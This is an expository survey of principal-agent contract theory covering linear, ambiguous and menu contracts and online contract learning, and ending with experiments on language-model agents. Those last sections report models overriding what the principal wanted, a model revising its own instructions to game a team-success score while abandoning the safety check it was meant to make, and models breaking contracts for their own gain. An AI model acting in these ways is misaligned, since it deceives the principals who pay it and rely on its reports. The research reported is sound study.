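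*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* also shows that the loss from paying a fixed share grows at most with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected worth of the agent's actions, and likewise with the logarithm of the ratio between their highest and lowest costs. A fixed share can therefore be far from the best contract only when the agent has many actions whose worth and costs both vary enormously.

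These bounds limit the loss, but it may still be substantial in an ordinary case. In the example with six results, the agent produces 2.01 on average without any effort. A fixed share pays him for that output too, and to get him to do more the principal must offer 67 per cent, which leaves her only 1.63. The best share to offer is therefore zero, and she keeps 2.01. The optimal contract would leave her 2.95. A single bonus of 2.2 for any result of 5 or more is simple but not linear, and it would leave her 2.89.

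### When only the averages are known

Another advantage of a share is that the agent's expected pay for each action depends only on the action's average worth. Suppose the principal in the three-action example knows the costs and the averages, but not how likely each result is. Action 2 might lead to the top result with probability 4/7 and otherwise to nothing, and action 3 might do so with probability 6/7. The averages are still 4 and 6. But if she pays 3 for the top result, action 2 gives the agent 0.71 after costs and action 3 gives him 0.57. He takes action 2, and her profit falls from 3.5 to 2.29. With a share of ½, she keeps 3 under either set of probabilities.

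*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* proves this in general. If the principal knows only the costs and averages, a linear contract does at least as well in the worst case as any other contract without fines. This assumption seems more natural than Carroll's, since an employer may have a good idea of average sales but a poor idea of how often a salesman has an exceptional month.

An agent who can gamble may produce such distributions himself. Under the contract that pays 3 for the top result, a result worth 1 earns him nothing, so he would gain by staking it on a fair one-in-seven chance of 7. This gamble turns the original actions into the two described above, and he takes action 2. To get him to take action 3, the principal must raise the payment for the top result to 3.5. She then pays 3 on average and keeps 3, which is no more than she would keep with a share of ½.

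Diamond (1995), in *Managerial Incentives*, reached the same conclusion for managers, who choose projects as well as how hard to work. If a manager can take any fair gamble and buy any fair insurance, proportional pay costs no more than any other schedule that induces effort. Diamond also found that the best schedule is close to proportional pay when the manager's choices matter much more than the cost of his effort, as long as the manager can vary the results in every direction.

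### An agent who can choose any distribution of results

Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, let the agent choose any probability distribution over the possible results, at a cost that varies smoothly with the distribution and is higher for better ones. Unlike Carroll's principal, theirs knows this cost.

When the only possible results are success and failure, the agent chooses the probability of success, *p*. If this costs him 5*p*² and he is risk-neutral, he raises *p* until the marginal cost, 10*p*, equals the bonus for success, so a bonus of 6 induces *p* = 0.6. With more possible results, the utility of the payment for each result must equal a constant plus the marginal cost of making that result more likely. The principal sets the constant as low as limited liability allows. The distribution of results she wants to induce then determines the payment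 for every result that can occur under it.

This reverses several results about agents with few choices.

- The principal can induce every distribution. The earlier obstacle was a cheaper mixture of other actions with the same probabilities. Here the agent can use such a mixture himself, so the cost of each distribution is already that of the cheapest way to produce it.
- Pay never falls as results improve, at least among the results that occur. If a result of 5 paid more than one of 6, he would shift probability from 6 to 5, which would save him effort and earn him more.
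- Pay no longer depends on how informative a result is. An agent who can change the probability of any result on its own leaves no fixed pattern of evidence that would distinguish work from slacking.

Pay is not always linear in this model, but it is a fixed share of the result in the important case where the agent's cost depends only on the average result *m*. Suppose that cost is *m*²/20. Making a result of 8 slightly more likely then raises his cost twice as much as the same increase in the likelihood of a result of 4. The principal therefore pays 0.4 per unit to induce an average of 4. If high results were disproportionately hard to produce, pay would have to rise faster than the result.

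No real agent has this much freedom. A salesman can try to sell more, but he cannot fine-tune the chance of selling exactly 37 units. Georgiadis and colleagues note that even without total freedom, the condition on payments must hold whenever the agent can make any small change to the target distribution and his cost is smooth around it. Between an agent with two levels of effort and one with complete control, the principal gains less from fine-tuning payments when she can rule out fewer of the agent's possible actions.

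### Contracts that leave the payment unclear

All these results concern a principal who states exactly what she will pay, but real contracts are often vaguer. An employment contract may require "professionalism and commitment", and a bonus may depend on a manager's judgment. In 2024, Dütting, Feldman, Peretz and Samuelson proposed a model in which the principal deliberately announces several payment rules without saying which one will apply. The agent then judges each action by the rule that is worst for him.

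An ambiguous contract can induce an action that no ordinary contract can. In the earlier example, where a bonus for success cannot induce the middle action whatever its size, the low, middle and high actions succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose the principal announces that she will pay either 10 for success or 10 for failure.

| Action | Cost | Average pay if success pays | Average pay if failure pays | Agent's payoff in the worse case |
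|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| High | 4 | 8 | 2 | −2 |

The agent is now willing to take the middle action because one rule deters the low action and the other deters the high one. An ordinary contract has to deter both at once. The model requires the principal to be indifferent between the rules once the agent has acted, as she is here. Otherwise, the agent could work out which rule she would apply.

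Dütting, Feldman and Rashti (2025) show in *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* that when the agent has *n* actions, the best ambiguous contract needs at most *n* − 1 payment rules, each of which pays for a single result. A principal limited to one rule may earn as little as 1/(*n* − 1) of what she would earn with no limit on the number of rules. Having just one rule fewer than *n* − 1 can halve her profit. If better results are always stronger evidence of effort, two rules are enough. In general, finding the best contract with a given number of rules is NP-hard unless that number is 1 or close to *n* − 1.

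This advantage requires an agent who always expects the worst and does not protect himself by randomizing. In the example, tossing a coin between the low and high actions imitates the middle one at a lower cost, and would leave him with 3 under either rule instead of 2. A principal who pays a fixed share has no use for ambiguity even with such an agent. If she announced two possible shares, the agent would know that she would always prefer to pay the lower one.

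## Contracts for an agent the principal does not know, since 2014

The linear program for the minimum payment needs the agent's costs and the chance of each result. A company that hires a new online worker for every small task knows neither. If it knows how common each kind of worker is, it can look for the contract that does best on average. Otherwise it has to learn from the results of the contracts it offers.

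### Two kinds of agent and one bonus

Suppose a success is worth 30 to the principal, and a project succeeds half the time if the agent works and never if he slacks. Working costs half of all agents 2 and the other half 6. A low-cost agent will work for a bonus of 4 for success, while a high-cost agent needs 12.

| Bonus | Principal keeps from a cheap agent | Principal keeps from a dear agent | Average |
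|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for everyone | 13 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 12 for everyone | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 or 12, if she can tell them apart | 13 | 9 | 11 |

With the low bonus, the principal loses the high-cost agents' work. The high bonus pays low-cost agents 6 on average for work that costs them 2. The high bonus is better for her here, but if more than 69 per cent of agents were low-cost, she would do better to offer the low one.

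An agent's *type* is his costs and probabilities. A principal can try to separate the types by offering a *menu* of contracts and letting the agent choose. In this example a menu doesn't help. If she offers both bonuses, every agent takes the higher one. She could add a fixed sum to the lower bonus, but an agent would choose it only if it left him at least as well off as the higher bonus would. A lower bonus never makes him create a larger total gain, so she cannot earn more this way than by offering the higher bonus alone.

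### When a menu helps

A menu of contracts can help when there are more than two results. Suppose a salesman knows one of four regions well, but the firm doesn't know which. If he works, at a cost of 1, he makes a sale in his own region half the time. If he only answers the phone, he makes at most one sale, with probability 0.1 in each of the other three regions.

A single contract has to pay 5 per sale to get all four types to work, because it also rewards answering the phone. With a menu, the firm offers four contracts, each paying 2.5 for a sale in one named region. A salesman who picks the contract for his own region and works gets 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. He would also get 0.25 by picking another region's contract and answering the phone, so he is willing to work. The menu cuts the firm's average payment from 2.5 to 1.25.

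Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues (2023) used larger examples of this kind in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* to show that the best menu can earn many times as much as the best single contract. The ratio can grow with the logarithm of the number of types or, with only three types, in proportion to the number of actions.

A menu can also include lotteries. In an example adapted from Guruganesh and colleagues, type A can do nothing or produce 400 at a cost of 360. Type B can produce 50 without effort or 100 at a cost of 25. The two types are equally common. Type A works only if it receives at least 90 per cent of the output, and type B makes an effort only if it receives at least 50 per cent. No single share leaves the principal more than 25 on average.

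The principal does better by offering the agent a choice between a certain share of 50 per cent and a lottery that pays him a 90 per cent share with a one-in-three chance and nothing otherwise. The agent learns the result of the lottery before he decides what to do. Type B prefers the certain share, which gives him 25, to the lottery, which gives him 21.7. Type A gets zero either way, so he takes the lottery if he breaks ties in her favour. She keeps 50 from type B and 13.3 on average from type A, or 31.7 overall.

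### Computing contracts for many types

When the agent has only one possible type, the principal solves one linear program for each action. With several types, she must also decide which action each type should take, and 5 actions and 20 types give about 95 trillion combinations. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) proved in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that even getting within a certain small percentage of the best profit is NP-hard, whether the principal offers a single contract or a menu.

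Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, found a stronger obstacle for single contracts. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, the share of the best profit that any fast method can guarantee must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of types. The guarantee from a contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the result shrinks at the same rate, so this contract does well compared with others that a computer can find quickly. If there are only a few types or a few possible results, a fast method finds the best single contract.

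*Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022) introduced menus of lotteries, which are more complicated but easier to compute. Averaging two such menus gives another, so the set of possible menus is convex, and a fast algorithm can get as close to the best profit as the principal likes.

According to *Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026), the problem is still not easy when types differ only in their cost per unit of effort, though a fast method can get within any fixed amount of the best profit.

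### Learning from repeated offers

A principal who doesn't know how common each type is can experiment. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) considers a company that posts small tasks on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A different worker arrives each round, and the company sees only the quality of his work before it sets the next contract.

Such methods aim for low *regret*, the difference between what the best single contract would have earned over all rounds and what the principal earned. In the example with two cost types, a bonus of 12 earns her 9 per round and a bonus of 4 earns her 6.5, so ten rounds at the lower bonus add 25 to her regret. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, her average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

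Ho and colleagues' method divides the possible contracts into regions and splits the promising ones more finely as results come in. They could compare it only with the best contract on a chosen list, such as a list of contracts with payments in whole cents. They could not say in general how much better a contract between two on the list might be.

The problem is difficult because a small change in the bonus can make profit jump. With the two cost types, the principal earns 8.95 per round from a bonus of 12.1, almost as much as from the best bonus, but only 4.5 from a bonus of 11.9, because high-cost agents stop working.

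### Why a share is easier to learn

A principal who pays a fixed share can protect herself by setting the share slightly too high. An extra percentage point costs her at most one per cent of the result's value. Dütting and colleagues call this a "safe" direction.

This property leads to a simple method. Suppose profits lie between 0 and 1, and she tries *K* evenly spaced shares over *T* rounds.

1. The first share on her list above the best one loses at most 1/*K* per round, or *T*/*K* in total.
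2. Finding out which of the *K* shares is best costs her about √(*KT*).
3. The two losses are equal when *K* = *T*<sup>1/3</sup>, which gives a regret of about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

With a million rounds, she would try 100 shares and incur regret of about 10,000, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constant factors. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* that regret of this order is achievable and that no method can do substantially better in general.

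Raising the payments in a general contract is riskier. In the three-action example of Dütting and colleagues, the best contract pays 3 for the result worth 7 and nothing for the other two. If the principal adds 0.01 to the payment for the middle result, the agent switches from action 3 to action 2, and the principal's profit falls from 3.5 to 2.5. The change is safe only if she also raises the top payment enough, for example to 3.04. Raising both payments this way applies the small bonus from the first section, which moves every payment a little towards the full value of its result.

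Zhu and colleagues proved that profit never falls by much in that direction or nearby directions. Their method uses narrow cones pointing in that direction to cover the space of contracts, and tries one contract from each cone. But the number of cones grows exponentially with the number of possible results.

Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, showed that with *m* possible results, the lowest regret any method can guarantee grows as *T*<sup>*m*/(*m*+1)</sup>, up to logarithmic factors. They also pointed out that Zhu and colleagues' earlier proof of a lower bound does not establish the stated rate for more than two results, and replaced that proof.

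At this rate, the average loss per round is about *T*<sup>−1/(*m*+1)</sup>. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.01 takes 100<sup>*m*+1</sup> rounds, which is a million with two results and a trillion with five. With a fixed share, a million rounds are enough however many results there are. Dividing "good" work into "good" and "very good" may thus allow the principal to write a better contract but make it take far longer to find.

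### Faster learning with more structure

In the hardest cases in Zhu and colleagues' proof, the agent's number of actions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) gives a faster method for an agent with few actions.

The principal offers each contract many times and records how often each result occurs. If two contracts produce similar frequencies, she treats the agent's responses as the same action. She then looks for the boundaries between contracts that lead to different actions, starting again whenever she discovers a new action. With *n* actions, regret is at most of order *m*<sup>*n*</sup>*T*<sup>4/5</sup>. Over a long enough period, this is lower than the general rate if there are more than four results.

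The method needs a cap on payments. Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved that without one, no number of rounds guarantees a nearly optimal contract, because the best contract may include a payment larger than any the principal has tried.

Learning is also easier if the principal knows everything except the agent's cost. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, studied agents who either work or slack, with known probabilities for each result. Whether an agent works then depends only on how much more he expects to earn by working. The principal can search over this one quantity, so the number of possible results no longer matters. Regret is of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup> if the cost can change every round and √*T* if it stays the same. With a fixed cost, she can estimate it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values,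 then pay slightly more than her estimate.

Some principals can run a pilot before they commit. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, gives the example of a music platform that tries out royalty rates on a small group of musicians. Suppose the platform can work out from the pilot what it would have earned from this group at any rate. To find a rate that earns within *ε* of the best with probability 1 − *δ*, it needs a sample of order ln(1/*δ*)/*ε*². This is about as many musicians as it would need to estimate the profit from a single rate, and it does not depend on the number of possible actions or results.

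The result concerns how the sample size must grow. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, the constant in the proof gives a sample of about 3 million musicians for the guarantee to hold. Høgsgaard did not try to reduce that constant, so a much smaller pilot may work well.

### An agent who learns from past payoffs

All these methods assume that each agent best-responds to the current contract. In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) instead considered one long-term agent who keeps a running total of what each action would have earned him and nearly always takes the action with the highest total. Many common learning algorithms work roughly like this.

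In their example, scaled here so that a success is worth 12, the agent has three actions.

| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Bonus at which he switches to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

If the agent best-responds, the principal keeps 4 per round with a bonus of either 4 or 8. Suppose instead that the agent learns over 200 rounds, and she pays a bonus slightly above 8 for the first 100. He takes action 3, and she keeps about 4 per round. By round 100, actions 2 and 3 would each have earned him a total of about 200.

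She then stops paying. The total for action 3 falls by 6 per round and the total for action 2 by only 2, so he switches to action 2. The total for action 2 does not reach zero until round 200, so he keeps working without pay. She gets 6 per round during this time, which raises her average over all 200 rounds from 4 to 5. He ends with about zero.

Guruganesh and colleagues proved that paying a fixed share and then cutting it to zero is the best strategy against such an agent if the project can only succeed or fail, or if the principal uses only linear contracts. In some problems, both parties do better than under the best unchanging contract because the agent does more productive work in the early rounds.

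The principal's gain depends on knowing how long the relationship will last. In the example, she would have gained nothing if it had ended at round 100, and the agent would stop working if it went on much beyond round 200. The advantage she can guarantee shrinks as the range of possible lengths widens.

The gain also disappears if the agent uses a more sophisticated learning algorithm that checks whether he would have done better by replacing one action with another in just the rounds where he took it. The principal can then do no better than repeat the best single contract. A person who can read his contract would presumably stop working soon after the pay stopped, so the model fits better where the incentives are implicit, as for a new team member who has to learn from experience what his boss rewards.

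### Jobs with several steps

When a job has several steps, the agent must also consider how his work now affects what he can earn later. The principal can compute the minimum payments by working backwards from the last step.

Suppose a builder prepares a site and, if that succeeds, builds on it. At each step, work costs him 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. For the second step, the smallest bonus for success that makes him work is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The principal then pays 2 on average, which leaves the builder a rent of 1 after his cost. The first step on its own would also need a bonus of 2.5, but 1.5 is enough because a ready site also lets him earn the second step's rent of 1.

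*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent whose beliefs about the job are wrong. At each step, the principal solves the usual linear program, except that the incentive constraints use the agent's probabilities, because he acts on them. Her expected payment is still calculated with the true probabilities.

An agent with wrong beliefs can be very cheap to hire. Suppose work costs him 1, and he believes it produces an exceptional result with probability 0.2, but the true probability is 0.05. If slacking never produces that result, promising him 5 for it is enough to make him work. The principal pays only 0.25 on average, less than the agent's cost of working. The agent accepts the contract because the participation constraint holds under his beliefs, but he would be better off refusing.

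Simulations by Yılmaz and colleagues showed the same pattern. In 20 randomly generated three-step problems, the principal on average promised more to an agent with wrong beliefs than to one who shared hers, but she kept more and paid him less, so he received less than he expected.

In practice the principal must first find out what the agent believes. In the simulations she starts with a list of 300 possible sets of beliefs and rules some out by watching his actions. She learns nothing about his beliefs from the results of those actions, because the results follow the true probabilities. When his actual beliefs were on the list and each job had three steps, her estimates settled on those beliefs. When each job had only one step, or his beliefs were not on the list, her estimates did not always settle, and small errors sometimes caused her large losses. This version is easier than the usual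 hidden-action problem, because she knows his costs and sees his actions.

### Agents who shape what the principal learns

An agent who thinks ahead may behave differently while the principal is learning about him. For example, a driver may take unusual care while his insurer monitors him so that he gets a lower premium afterwards. *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (Dahleh, Horel and Niazi, 2024) studies a principal who sets the reward for a second stage according to what the agent did in the first.

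Suppose *y* units of work cost the agent *y*², and the first-stage rate is 10 per unit. He would normally do 5 units. If he does 5.1, he loses only 0.01 in the first stage, because his payoff is almost flat near its peak. If the extra work raises his second-stage rate from 10 to 10.1, he gains 0.50. Dahleh and colleagues proved that when an agent's cost can take any positive value, only a second-stage rate that ignores the first stage keeps every type of agent honest. Such a rate doesn't use what the principal has learned.

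The principal can do better if there are only a few types. If the nearest other type would do 6 units, imitating that type lowers the agent's payoff by 1, so a small difference in the second-stage rate does not tempt him. If the principal also sees what the agent does in the second stage, she can penalise him for behaving inconsistently.

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, considered an agent who chooses which of his possible actions to reveal to the principal. The principal believes that these are his only actions and offers the contract that would be best for her if they were.

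Suppose a success is worth 10 to the principal, and the agent can guarantee it at a cost of 2. If she knew this, she would pay him 2 and keep 8. If she cannot check his costs, he can claim that the work costs him 10. She then gains nothing by hiring him, but if she hires him anyway, she pays 10 and he keeps 8. If he claimed 9.9 instead, she would strictly prefer to hire him.

If she can check his costs, he can still gain by wasting effort. He raises his real cost for the job to 4 and also shows her a half-hearted option that costs 1 and succeeds half the time. He can create this option by tossing a coin to decide whether to do the job efficiently or not at all. She must now pay 6 for a success to make him prefer the full job, which leaves her 4. She would also keep 4 if she paid 2 for a success and accepted the half-hearted option. If she chooses the full job, he gets 6 − 4 = 2 instead of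 nothing, but the waste reduces the total gain from 8 to 6.

Deng and Li proved that by choosing what to reveal, the agent can always secure at least 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the first-best gain, which is 2.9 in this example. This holds even when the principal can check his costs. The principal never benefits, and she may be left with a tiny fraction of the gain when the agent's actions differ greatly in value. The result holds only if she never suspects that the list is incomplete. If she did, she could offer a share with Carroll's guarantee against unknown actions.

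## Contracts with language models as agents, since 2023

Dütting and colleagues give the example of a brand that uses an AI agent to create a marketing campaign. The agent runs on a language model, a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by the token or by subscription. The brand could instead pay based on the profit or attention the campaign brings.

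How well the theory fits a contract with a language model depends on whether the agent is the company running the model or the model itself. The standard theory applies directly to the company, which pays for the computing and keeps the money it earns. The model has no expenses of its own. Whether telling it about a payment changes what it does depends on how its developer trained it, and researchers have to test the effect by experiment.

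### Paying a company that runs a model

A customer who buys text usually cannot see which model wrote it. Suppose a provider can produce a text with a large model at a cost of 4 or with a small one at a cost of 1, and the customer pays 8 for the tokens either way. The provider keeps 4 if it uses the large model and 7 if it uses the small one. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, pointed out this incentive to use the small model and proposed paying according to an automatic check of quality.

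Suppose texts from the large model pass the check 80 per cent of the time and texts from the small one 50 per cent. The large model costs the provider 3 more and raises the chance of a pass by 0.3, so a payment of 10 per pass is enough to get the provider to use it. The customer still pays 8 on average, but the provider now keeps 4 with either model, so it no longer gains by switching to the small one.

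Because the customer rarely knows the provider's computing costs, Saig and colleagues designed *cost-robust* contracts, which give the provider a reason to use the model the customer wants as long as costs stay within known limits. If the customer knows only that the large model costs at most 3.6 more than the small one, she can pay 12 per pass, or 9.6 on average. When the provider has several cheaper models, the best cost-robust contract corresponds to a statistical test that can distinguish the wanted model from all of them. In calculations for the Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, released in 2023, cost-robust contracts did only slightly worse than contracts designed with known costs.

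A subscription adds a further problem because the customer can leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) requires a contract to give the provider no reason to use a cheaper model, whichever of many possible rules the customer follows for leaving. The best contracts use a running likelihood ratio. In the example, the ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With the small model, the ratio averages no more than 1 when the customer leaves, whatever her rule for leaving. With the large model, it grows by an average of 36 per cent with each text. Pay that rises with the ratio therefore rewards use of the large model without rewarding lucky timing in the customer's departure.

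### Choosing a model and a token budget

A provider can also save money by having the model write fewer tokens, though many models answer hard questions better after writing out some reasoning. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) let the agent choose both a model and a number of tokens. The principal sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays the agent a share *α* of their value.

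Sreenivas and Larson assume that accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

*q* = *M*(1 − e<sup>−*k*(*x* − *b*)</sup>).

Here *x* is the number of tokens, *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, *k* measures how quickly it gets there, and *b* is the number of tokens it needs before it produces any correct answers. If a token costs *c*, the agent adds tokens until one more would earn only its cost, which happens at

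*x* = *b* + ln(*α*/*τ*)/*k*, where *τ* = *c*/(*Mk*).

A higher share therefore buys more tokens, and it may also lead the agent to switch to a more capable model.

To estimate *M*, *k* and *b*, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and MMLU-Pro, a set covering many subjects. The curves fitted the results closely. The following figures use their MATH estimates for two Llama 3.2 models, which have 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger model costs four times as much per token. The theory predicts that the agent switches to it at a share of 0.367, where both models leave him equally well off. One unit of money is what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the principal.

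| At a share of 0.367 | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 695 | 592 |
| Accuracy | 47% | 70% |
| Computing cost | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Agent keeps | 14 | 14 |
| Principal keeps | 30 | 45 |

If the agent had only the larger model, the principal would do best by offering a share of 0.23, and she would keep 49. But with the smaller model also available, the agent uses it at that share, so she has to offer 0.367 to get him to use the larger one. The cheaper option makes her pay more for the better one, as action 2 did in the three-action example.

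Sreenivas and Larson then replaced the agent with a *bandit algorithm*, which learns the best-paying option by trial and error. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm received a random share and 16 questions, and chose a model and a token budget. The table compares the predicted switching shares with those the algorithm learned.

| Models | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
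|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 1.5 and 7 billion | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 1 billion and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

In all ten cases where the theory predicted a switch, the learned share was within 16 per cent of the prediction. In four other cases the theory predicted no switch, and the algorithm always used the predicted model. In two of those four, the more capable model's extra accuracy would not have covered its extra cost to the agent even at a share of 100 per cent. A second algorithm, acting as the principal, chose among 21 shares for 3,000 rounds and ended close to the predicted best share.

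Sreenivas and Larson helped the algorithms by setting the larger model's price so that most pairs would have a switching point, and by building the form of the theoretical payoff into the information the agent's algorithm used. A simpler algorithm without the payoff form behaved similarly but learned more slowly. The experiment shows that a profit-seeking program can find its best response by trial and error, but it did not use any real provider's prices.

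In all of this, the language models were only tools. When Sreenivas and Larson asked a much stronger language model to choose the tool and the token budget, it usually picked the right tool but not the right budget.

### Telling a model about payments

In the first experiments with a language model as the agent, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, a simple online shopping task. They reported in *Of Models and Tin Men* that both models sometimes overrode what the principal wanted. In *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025), Kirshner, Pan and Wu studied contract design with language models choosing contracts and effort.

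Models differ widely in how they respond to payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o cooperated too much in standard economic games and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, came closer to maximizing its payoff. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating. Lu and colleagues also propose further training to change a model's preferences, so a developer may be able to control how strongly it responds to payments.

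Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite several studies in which language models behaved as if they maximized expected utility, but warn that nobody can be sure what the models are optimizing. A model could choose consistently and still give no weight to the principal's payments, in which case the theory would not apply to it.

### A costly favour for a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) compares models' choices directly with the best response in a game built on Holmström's theory of teams. Each of two agents has a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by making a query. An agent that queries can warn its partner, but it gives up a reward of 0.35 for answering a question of its own.

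In the simplest version, a script plays the partner, and the team succeeds exactly when the model queries. Success is worth 1, and the model gets a share *α* of it. If a query costs *k*, the model gains by querying when *α* is above 0.35 + *k*. At a cost of 0.1, for example, a model that best-responds should query when its share exceeds 0.45.

Malenfant tested each model on 3,015 decisions, using nine query costs and many shares. Three models switched between not querying and querying close to the predicted share. The middle columns of the table show how often they queried when the share was near that value.

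| Model | Share 0.05 too low | Exactly indifferent | Share 0.05 above | Average error in the switching share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |

The middle column tests the usual assumption that an indifferent agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. When indifferent, Opus always did what was best for the team and Nemotron almost never did, so a principal could rely on this assumption with Opus but not with Nemotron. A bonus of 0.05 was enough to get all three models to do what was best for the team.

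Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share and cost. Raising the share from low to high made Muse query 23 percentage points more often, but Fable only 5. When querying lowered their own payoff, Fable still queried 98 per cent of the time and Opus 46 per cent. Opus's small average error therefore describes its behaviour only near the switching point.

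All five models could identify the higher-paying action at least 99.7 per cent of the time, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these choices. In their written reasoning, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner away from the unsafe option. A principal who assumed that the agent was self-interested would therefore pay Fable for queries it would have made anyway.

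The same models behaved differently in the full game, where language models played both parts. Fable queried 56 per cent of the time when queries were free and 6 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 70 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.3. At that cost, an agent whose partner queries would earn more by answering its own question, although the pair's total payoff is the same whether both query or neither does. Sol therefore followed its private payoff closely when the partner's behaviour was fixed, but cooperated more than a self-interested partner would in the full game. A model's response to payment in one setting does not reliably predict its response in another.

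Rewarding team success can also fail to induce queries. Malenfant let Muse repeatedly revise its own instructions to raise the score. Team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while queries almost disappeared. In these games, the option that looked most valuable was always the unsafe one, and the new instructions were to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the pattern was reversed. Under the original pattern, guessing worked as well as querying and cost less, so no payment for success alone could have made querying worthwhile.

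Malenfant tested these models in the summer of 2026, before that autumn's flagship models came out. The payoffs were also only numbers in the models' instructions. A model that acts on them may just be following instructions, so it is unclear whether a promised payment would change how it does ordinary work.

### Measuring the response

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour changes with an incentive instead of assuming a best response, and calls this measure *incentive elasticity*. Su requires an incentive to be something the principal can set and the agent can observe. It must also depend on verified results and change what the agent can do or what it receives. A bonus that the agent cannot spend has an elasticity of zero. Su suggests rewarding long-running personal assistants with things they can use, such as more computing power or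 wider permissions.

Su ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks whose results a program could check. Mentioning incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success (*p* = 0.62). A policy that allocated more computing raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. With that increase in cost, even a policy that always succeeds produces more successes per unit of cost only if the original success rate was below 1/4.8, or 21 per cent.

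An experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect of the wording. The improvement from extra computing is not evidence of best response either, since a model that ignored incentives would also solve more tasks with more computing. Su's evidence for making resources depend on past performance comes from a simulation whose agent is designed to respond to incentives.

Su's result need not conflict with Malenfant's. In Malenfant's game, the payoffs determine which of two actions is better for the model. Su's tasks have only one goal, and a model that already does its best cannot try harder.

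### When a model makes the promise

The theory also depends on the principal keeping her word. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested how well language models negotiate and carry out contracts written in ordinary language. The models negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, and they left out useful clauses for different circumstances. They also broke contracts when doing so benefited them, even though keeping the contracts would have secured the gains from trade.

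The paper concludes that reliable contracts between AI agents will need real institutional incentives. For example, the user could deposit the money in advance with a third party, who releases it once the agreed result arrives.
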